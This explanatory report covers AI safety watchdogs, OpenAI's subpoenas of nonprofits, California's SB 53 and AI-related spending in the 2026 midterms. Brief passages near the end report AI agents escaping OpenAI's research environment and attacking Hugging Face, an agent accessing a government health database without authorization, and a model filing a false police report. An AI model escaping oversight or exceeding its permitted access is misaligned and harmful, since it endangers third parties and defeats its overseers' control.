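In a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Johnston discussed using the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs on AI companies. These watchdogs press food companies to promise better conditions for animals by a certain date, then name the ones that miss it. AI companies had already made some similar promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen of them told the British and South Korean governments that by 10 February 2025 they would adopt policies for testing their most advanced models against "red lines".

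The Midas Project graded the results on a public tracker. In a press release distributed by EIN Presswire (2025) nine days after the deadline, it reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Grading took some judgment, because a policy could meet the deadline and still contain disclaimers that seemed to let the company abandon it if competitors behaved worse.

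The group also tracks edits to companies' safety policies, which might otherwise go unnoticed. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported that xAI had violated its August 2025 policy soon after publishing it, and cited AI Lab Watch, another group that tracks safety practices. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the companies letter grades, and none got higher than a C+ in the July 2026 edition, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

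Johnston's largest project in 2025 was The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed from a little-known nonprofit into a big business. The Midas Project released it with the Tech Oversight Project and based it partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Midas Project also organized an open letter that asked OpenAI for more transparency about its restructuring and collected more than 10,000 signatures. Johnston was the group's only employee, and it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

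A company can ignore a watchdog's report if reporters, customers and regulators ignore it too. Watchdogs gained some leverage in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect and made it illegal for large AI developers to break their own published safety plans.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how much harm their abilities could do. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might help people carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in the safety report published with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

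The framework calls for special safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project read it as requiring those safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

OpenAI disputed this reading (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the new safety report to clarify the intended meaning.

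The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure how independently the model could work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests, and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not find the rule ambiguous.

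The point about timing is hard to answer because SB 53 lets a company write and change its own plan, so OpenAI could have fixed the sentence before the launch. A safety plan restricts a company very little if the company can decide what the plan means while launching the product. But OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating as a precaution, and companies might rate their models more leniently if caution brings legal trouble. The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

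### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk co-founded it and contributed $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI later added a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control, and in December 2024 it proposed to let a for-profit company run the business instead.

AI safety groups worried mostly about who would control OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, so in principle they could hold back a dangerous model even if investors lost money. Directors of an ordinary company would find such a decision much harder to justify to shareholders.

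Other charities worried about the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation questioned how much of the new company the nonprofit would own, and asked the attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets through independent oversight. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that those assets belong to the public.

The critics ran several overlapping campaigns against the change. Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, joined an open letter called Not For Private Gain. Encode also worked on The Midas Project's letter, and the campaign group Ekō ran a petition. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) also opposed the change.

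Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over what he called a betrayal of its founding aims. He asked a federal court in California to block the conversion until it had decided the case. Encode supported that request with an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside a lawsuit to inform the judge. Judges consider the public interest before granting such an order, and Encode's brief argued that if OpenAI was close to building transformative AI, the public had a strong interest in keeping it under a charity with a legal duty to put safety and public benefit first. Delaware's attorney general also filed an amicus brief.

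Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion in March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered an early trial, citing the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring in October, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received a stake worth about $130 billion.

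The critics had therefore won on formal control, but they probably achieved less in practice. The foundation and the company share all but one of their board members, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company on the foundation's behalf also help to run it.

### Who received subpoenas, and for what

Before a trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. A third-party subpoena demands evidence from people outside the lawsuit. A party's lawyers can issue one without asking the judge. The recipient can object in writing, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless a judge orders it. Lawyers often ask for too much at first and then negotiate.

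OpenAI had filed its own claims against Musk, accusing him of harassing the company. In February 2025 he had led a $97.4 billion bid to buy it. Evidence that he was also paying for or directing a campaign by nonprofits could have helped OpenAI prove harassment.

On 19 August a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home in Oklahoma. Johnston was in California and heard about it from his roommate. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received one personally in August, and FLI received one on 2 October. By 20 October at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, and five have described in some detail what it wanted.

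| Nonprofit | Part in the restructuring campaign | Demands that went beyond links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Amicus brief, two open letters | All funders, documents on OpenAI's structure, documents on SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | The OpenAI Files, one open letter | All funders, documents on OpenAI's structure and investors |
| LASST | One open letter | All funders, documents on OpenAI's structure, documents on two California bills |
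| Ekō | Petition | All funders, documents on OpenAI's structure |
| San Francisco Foundation | Appeal to the attorney general | Documents on OpenAI's structure |

The other two were FLI and CANI. The two bills in LASST's subpoena were SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501 might have barred OpenAI's conversion.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed them. Six concerned links to Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or FLI, or bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, OpenAI asked for:

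- the name of every funder, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

### How Calvin's subpoena became public

The San Francisco Standard reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin and Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarized the story and quoted Calvin, who thought OpenAI found it hard to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. The early coverage could easily give readers the impression that OpenAI had asked only about Musk and Zuckerberg.

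Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to publish the rest of the story because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He posted it on X on 10 October. A sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. While the legislature was still debating the bill, OpenAI had demanded his private messages about it, including those with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

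Calvin had another reason to speak up, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had just written that the company "worked to improve" SB 53. But Calvin remembered OpenAI's letter asking Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. He thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

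The deputy's involvement made the story more dramatic, but Kwon disputed the impression it gave. He said OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin in advance to arrange a time.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote about the subpoenas in a personal capacity, saying that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He recalled an earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company. OpenAI had treated those agreements as a mistake and corrected it, he said, and should have learned that it could lose the public's trust by even seeming to target "the little guy". Helen Toner, a former board member who had tried to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but accused it of dishonesty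 and intimidation in its policy work.

### Routine litigation or intimidation?

Kwon defended the subpoenas, arguing that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions. He said Encode had been among the first to support Musk and had not fully disclosed who funded it. He found it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk and wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. The Midas Project had not joined the lawsuit, but Kwon said it was one of several groups, some of them new, that had campaigned for the same result as Musk. He said the word "all" in the requests was standard language that lawyers expect to narrow, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

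OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing a takeover, according to court filings described by Fortune (2026), although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. Musk had also been an early donor to FLI. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta as well, so it did not single out small groups. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also called the request too burdensome.

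Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply, which thezvi reproduces. He noted that Encode was not a party to the case. Nonprofits often file amicus briefs, and in his view companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Encode's brief already included information about its funding. LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief, but all three had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticized Musk. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of harassment by Musk if it kept its requests narrow, but said a company has no general right to know who funds its critics. Page had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter with several of the groups, so he was not neutral.

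James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such links to Musk seemed speculative and that it was hard to see how they would matter to the lawsuit. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs.

OpenAI's explanation justifies asking these groups about Musk, but not asking for every document about SB 53. Kwon was right that lawyers negotiate over the word "all", but that doesn't explain why OpenAI included the bill in its requests, since a law on safety reporting has no obvious connection to harassment by Musk. The request to LASST about SB 1047 is a little easier to defend because Musk had publicly supported that bill.

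OpenAI's motive is less certain. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That would explain the breadth of the requests just as well as a plan to frighten critics. But Kwon defended what the lawyers had done when he could have blamed them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Lee exaggerated when he called the tactics "scorched-earth".

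### What the court and the evidence showed

The court began to limit OpenAI's discovery before most of the subpoena dispute became public. In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI seek discovery on Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on Meta's role for the time being.

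That decision was about the bid, and no judge is known to have ruled on whether Encode or The Midas Project had to answer their subpoenas. Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said in October that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that discovery had closed. If OpenAI thought the documents were important, it could have asked the court to order Encode to produce them.

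No evidence has become public that Musk funded or directed Encode or The Midas Project, and both deny it. One of OpenAI's clues, a very weak one, was that the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the couple who owned the house explained that the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

Kwon could still say that most of OpenAI's questions had gone unanswered, because the groups had not given the company full lists of their donors. Some had good reasons to refuse. Johnston said that a full answer would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. Some of those former employees had spoken in confidence.

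### What it cost the recipients

Johnston had to find a lawyer, who told him the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. He then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The lack of insurance may be the most lasting damage, since a single libel suit could bankrupt a group that publishes accusations against rich companies.

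Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin thought this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. The subpoenas also took up time in the weeks before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. Bell called them a distraction because people talked about subpoenas instead of what would happen to the charity's assets.

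If OpenAI's subpoenas were meant to silence critics, they failed. Calvin's account brought Encode far more attention than its amicus brief had, and The Midas Project, Encode and LASST have all continued to challenge AI companies.

### The verdict in Musk's case

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she thought substantial evidence supported the finding and had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

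The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so their verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI had wronged the nonprofit or whether Encode was right about the public interest. Musk announced an appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

### Have other companies done the same?

No other frontier AI developer is publicly known to have subpoenaed a range of safety groups in this way. The closest comparison Grimmelmann made was to Musk, whose social media company X has sued nonprofits that criticized it.

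Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging in court California's requirement that AI developers disclose information about their training data. It argues that the rule violates its freedom of speech. LASST and a coalition of other groups are defending the law in a federal appeals court, according to S.T.O.P., a privacy group that also supports the law.

### From complaints to lawsuits

The Midas Project made another accusation under SB 53 in July 2026, this time against xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the group argued that the company may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. This complaint is simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because a regulator can check whether a company published a report without interpreting an ambiguous sentence in a safety plan.

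That same month, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's case rests partly on the comparison watchdogs make between what a company says and what it does. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company had missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta is suing under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

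A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and The Alliance for Secure AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and another in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

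One of the plaintiffs' lawyers is Tyler Whitmer of LASST, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. If the case reaches discovery, he and his colleagues will be able to demand OpenAI's documents.

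## Election groups and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support candidates friendly to the AI industry in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding AI back. Safety advocates responded with election groups of their own. By 6 November 2026, three days after the midterms, groups on the safety and populist side had spent $44.4 million for or against federal candidates, while the industry side had spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

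### Why lawmakers needed protection

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake builds up a very large fund, uses some of it to attack a few opponents, and rewards allies in both parties with the rest. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit within hours. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of Fairshake's influence comes from lawmakers' fear of being its next target. If that fear leads a legislator to drop a bill, the industry doesn't have to spend any money to stop it.

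Most of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The lead super PAC raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It passed much of this to two other super PACs: Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The network's main aim was a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

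Legislators with favorable polls still needed money for advertisements when the industry attacked them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to a safety super PAC for this reason. He told Transformer in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could.

Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* gives another argument for a rival fund. A fight between two large super PACs attracts attention, so more people will vote based on the issue. Politicians then have to care more about what voters want and less about what donors want, and voters want regulation.

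### Public First

Brad Carson, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman from Utah, announced Public First in November 2025. Its parent is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which works on public education and policy. Carson leads a super PAC for Democratic races, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads one for Republican races, Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, Public First, can work with either party.

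Separate arms let the network appeal to each party's voters in their own terms. Defending Our Values spent about $1 million on Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and an advertisement for her quoted in Wieder's *'I got crushed'* cites President Trump's praise for her. Wieder found many of the AI super PACs' advertisements, on both sides, very generic. That weakens Eth's argument, since an advertisement that never mentions AI won't make anyone vote on the issue, though it may still earn the candidate's gratitude.

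Public First asked candidates for the House, Senate, governor and attorney general to fill in a questionnaire. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the questions covered transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers, and how to divide AI policy between Washington and the states. The group wanted candidates who would support export controls on AI chips and oppose preemption unless it came with a strong federal standard. Its first advertisements, in February 2026, promoted two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

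Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but by 1 December the Democratic and Republican arms had reported spending for or against only 16 candidates. Some sympathizers disliked the choices. One commenter on Transformer's article accused Public First of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans.

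### Is Public First a vehicle for Anthropic?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election. But in May and June 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million directly to the super PACs and five employees gave about $2.15 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The largest employee gifts came from technical staff members Peter Lofgren ($999,900) and Shauna Kravec ($500,000).

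In April, Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Critics say Anthropic is paying for policies that would help its business. The company already does much of the testing and reporting it wants the law to require, so new rules might cost it less than they would cost its competitors. It also wants tighter chip controls and action against companies that copy American models, both of which would hurt Chinese rivals. Crozier (2026) made a broader version of this charge in the Washington Examiner in September, reporting in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies fund organizations that warn about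 AI.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is a weaker defense of Public First than it seems. If Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

A better reply is that most of the money came from donors other than Anthropic. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The July gift brings the total above $100 million, so Anthropic supplied less than 40%. Outsiders can't identify the donors behind most of the rest, or tell how much of it came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

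Much of this anonymous money went into elections. By 30 September the nonprofit had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million raised by the network's two party super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Anthropic's gifts could not pay for this, so the money must have come from donors the nonprofit has not named. Transformer had made the same point when the sum was $5.5 million, and found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency hid its donors.

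Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, but it also finances Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In a May complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) accused Leading the Future's affiliates Think Big and American Mission of illegally concealing whom they were paying.

Anthropic's policy requests are the best evidence against the charge. The company wants independent evaluations, fines, and a way for the government to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, including its own. A company looking only for an advantage would probably not ask to give regulators that power. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project accepts that well-funded groups deserve skepticism, but argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders are promoting the idea that AI safety is a corporate influence campaign because they want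 AI left unregulated.

None of this makes Public First independent of Anthropic, its largest known donor. If Carson published the names of the other large donors, people could judge the relationship for themselves.

### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two newer groups concentrated on defeating candidates instead of electing allies, so that politicians would see industry support as a liability. The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations had already tried a gentler approach in April 2026. In *COALITION LETTER* (2026), they asked Democratic members of Congress endorsed by Leading the Future, including Jimmy Gomez of California, to disavow the endorsement.

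Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. By mid-October its super PAC and affiliated nonprofit had raised $11.7 million, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Gold reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026) that Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules.

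Tomorrow Together is more closely tied to the Democratic Party. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy, and Democratic donors fund it. In October it announced $4 million in spending on close races.

Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they worry mainly about who controls AI. Public First was set up to make both parties responsible for AI safety, but the populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. That is close to the partisan split that early funders had feared. Before the election, Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

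### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the race for the 12th congressional district in October 2025. An early attack advertisement said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

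Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him, or 81% of its spending on all candidates through 1 December. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember.

Public First outspent its opponent by almost two to one on Bores, the politician it most wanted to protect, and he still lost. That could reasonably discourage a state legislator who is considering sponsoring an AI bill. But the industry gained little from Lasher's victory, because he had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It is also unclear from one primary whether the attacks caused Bores's loss, or whether he would have done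 worse without Public First's help.

Both networks had much better records in their other primaries. After the New York vote, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won ten of its 11 races.

These numbers are weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. White gives Fairshake as an example, which claimed winners in about 92% of its 2026 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to candidates who lost.

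### The industry pulls back

By autumn Leading the Future was losing donors' support. It reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted contributing. Hashim and Irwin think the network misjudged public opinion, which had hardened after AI agents escaped their developers' control that summer. One of its late gifts, of $200,000, supported Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

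The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other AI super PACs had also put most of their money into the primaries. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

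The totals vary with how spending is counted. Gage's figures come from Transformer's tracker, which covers selected committees and counts only money spent for or against candidates. Citation Needed attributes $37.3 million to Leading the Future alone, almost $10 million more than Gage gives for the whole industry side. Even by that count, the safety and populist groups spent more. Neither figure includes general advertising about AI policy by nonprofits such as Build American AI.

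### What happened in November

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million.

Public First's results split almost entirely by party. The Democrats it helped won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and is going to Congress. Four of the five Republicans for whom Gage gives results lost, though Defending Our Values had spent about $4.2 million supporting them.

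| Group | Supported, won | Supported, lost | Opposed, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (safe seats left out) | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (R) | – |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener (D), Pete Ricketts (R) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer (R) | – |
| Guardrails Alliance | – | – | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Jay Feely, Laurie Buckhout (R), Jimmy Gomez (D) |
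| Tomorrow Together | – | – | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (R) |

The two big networks supported opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Singer and $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, another Republican. Think Big spent about $310,000 supporting Moskowitz, a Democrat, who then defeated Singer.

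Gage credits the populist groups with a record of 11 for 11. That counts Husted twice, because both groups opposed him, so they had ten different targets.

### Why the results can't show what the money did

Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Of the 15 Republicans in the table, 14 lost. Three of the losers had industry support, four had Public First's support, and the other seven faced attacks from populist groups. A prediction that all 15 would lose, made without any knowledge of AI money, would have been wrong only about Ricketts.

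The populists' perfect record is especially weak evidence because of how they chose their targets. Tomorrow Together targeted Republicans in close races, who were the most likely to lose in a good year for Democrats. To measure the effect of its advertisements, researchers would need to compare these districts with similar ones where it did not advertise.

Spending by other groups makes the comparison even harder. In Ohio, crypto super PACs spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he beat Husted. Tomorrow Together's $4 million covered all its races, so the effect of its Ohio share would be very hard to detect among so much other spending.

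Gomez's defeat is more interesting because a Democratic wave doesn't explain why a Democrat lost. If the April letter reached him, he also had a public chance to distance himself from the industry's endorsement and didn't take it. Still, incumbents lose for many local reasons, and one race can't establish that the attacks worked.

The evidence that voters cared about AI is stronger than the evidence that AI advertising moved them. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which listed no candidates or parties. But people can oppose a data center over its electricity and water use without having any view on catastrophic risk.

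The defeats of Republicans backed by Public First may matter more than the group's overall record. Until January 2029, a federal AI law will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so safety advocates still need Republican support. Their election groups spent millions trying to elect sympathetic Republicans to Congress, but most of those candidates lost. After the vote, Carson said "we showed our might", and Leading the Future said it was already looking to 2028.

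## Newer groups, spin-offs and mergers

On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterms, 20 organizations wrote to Senate party leaders John Thune (Republican) and Chuck Schumer (Democrat) asking for binding safety rules for advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the letter. Most of the larger American safety groups signed it, along with consumer, family and progressive groups that work mainly on other issues.

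### The letter to the Senate

The signers cited the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human oversight, and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They argued that voluntary agreements let outsiders see only as much as the AI companies allowed. They wanted any federal law to:

- have the government, not the companies, set enforceable safety standards
- require independent audits of advanced models
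- set a national minimum and leave states free to pass stricter laws

They called this the least they would expect from Congress, and added that whistleblower protection and chatbot safety for children also deserved attention.

The request about state laws conflicted most clearly with the draft senators were then negotiating, which would have overridden those laws. The signers insisted on who should write the standards but left the content open. They did not name an agency, say how safe a model had to be, or explicitly ask for a power to stop a release, although ARI had proposed court orders for that purpose a month earlier. A general text is easier to sign, which may explain why both Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it.

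| Main field | Signers |
|---|---|
| AI safety and oversight | The Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, CAIS Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumers and technology policy | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Children, young people and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
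| Democracy and progressive causes | Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One |

Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary in June, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did not sign.

No labor union signed, and neither did ControlAI, PauseAI, PauseAI US, The Midas Project or the AI Policy Network, the lobbying group that works with the AI Policy Institute. ControlAI and the two Pause groups want governments to stop the most advanced development, so they may not have wanted to endorse rules that would let it continue. The other two absences are harder to explain, because the AI Policy Network lobbies for federal testing and The Midas Project had signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) a year earlier. Any of these groups may simply not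 have been asked, or may have answered too late.

### Secure AI Project: state bills

Secure AI Project writes AI safety policy and tries to get it through state legislatures. Its co-founders include Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, and Thomas Woodside, a senior policy adviser. In 2025, it co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. Tristan Williams, the former Center for AI Policy (CAIP) researcher, recommended it in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* to anyone who had been excited by SB 1047, and planned to donate to it himself.

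By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Secure AI Project had worked on at least two of them.

Secure AI Project now wants companies to do more than disclose their safety practices. In a 2025 press release from Encode AI, Woodside praised SB 53 for making those practices visible. When the group endorsed Tom Steyer, a Democrat, for governor of California, Beckstead said Steyer had committed to mandatory safety testing before a product goes on the market and to mandatory minimum safety standards, according to Steyer's campaign website. SB 53 does not require either. The group also has more to lose from federal preemption than most of the letter's signers, because Congress could cancel most of what the group has achieved.

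### The Alliance for Secure AI: persuading the public

The Alliance for Secure AI started in Washington in June 2025 as a 501(c)(3) charity that educates the public about the risks of advanced AI. It began with a six-figure advertising campaign with different messages for different political audiences, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*. This approach was probably most useful with conservatives, whose party controlled Congress and the White House. The Alliance opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and later opposed President Trump's December order against such laws.

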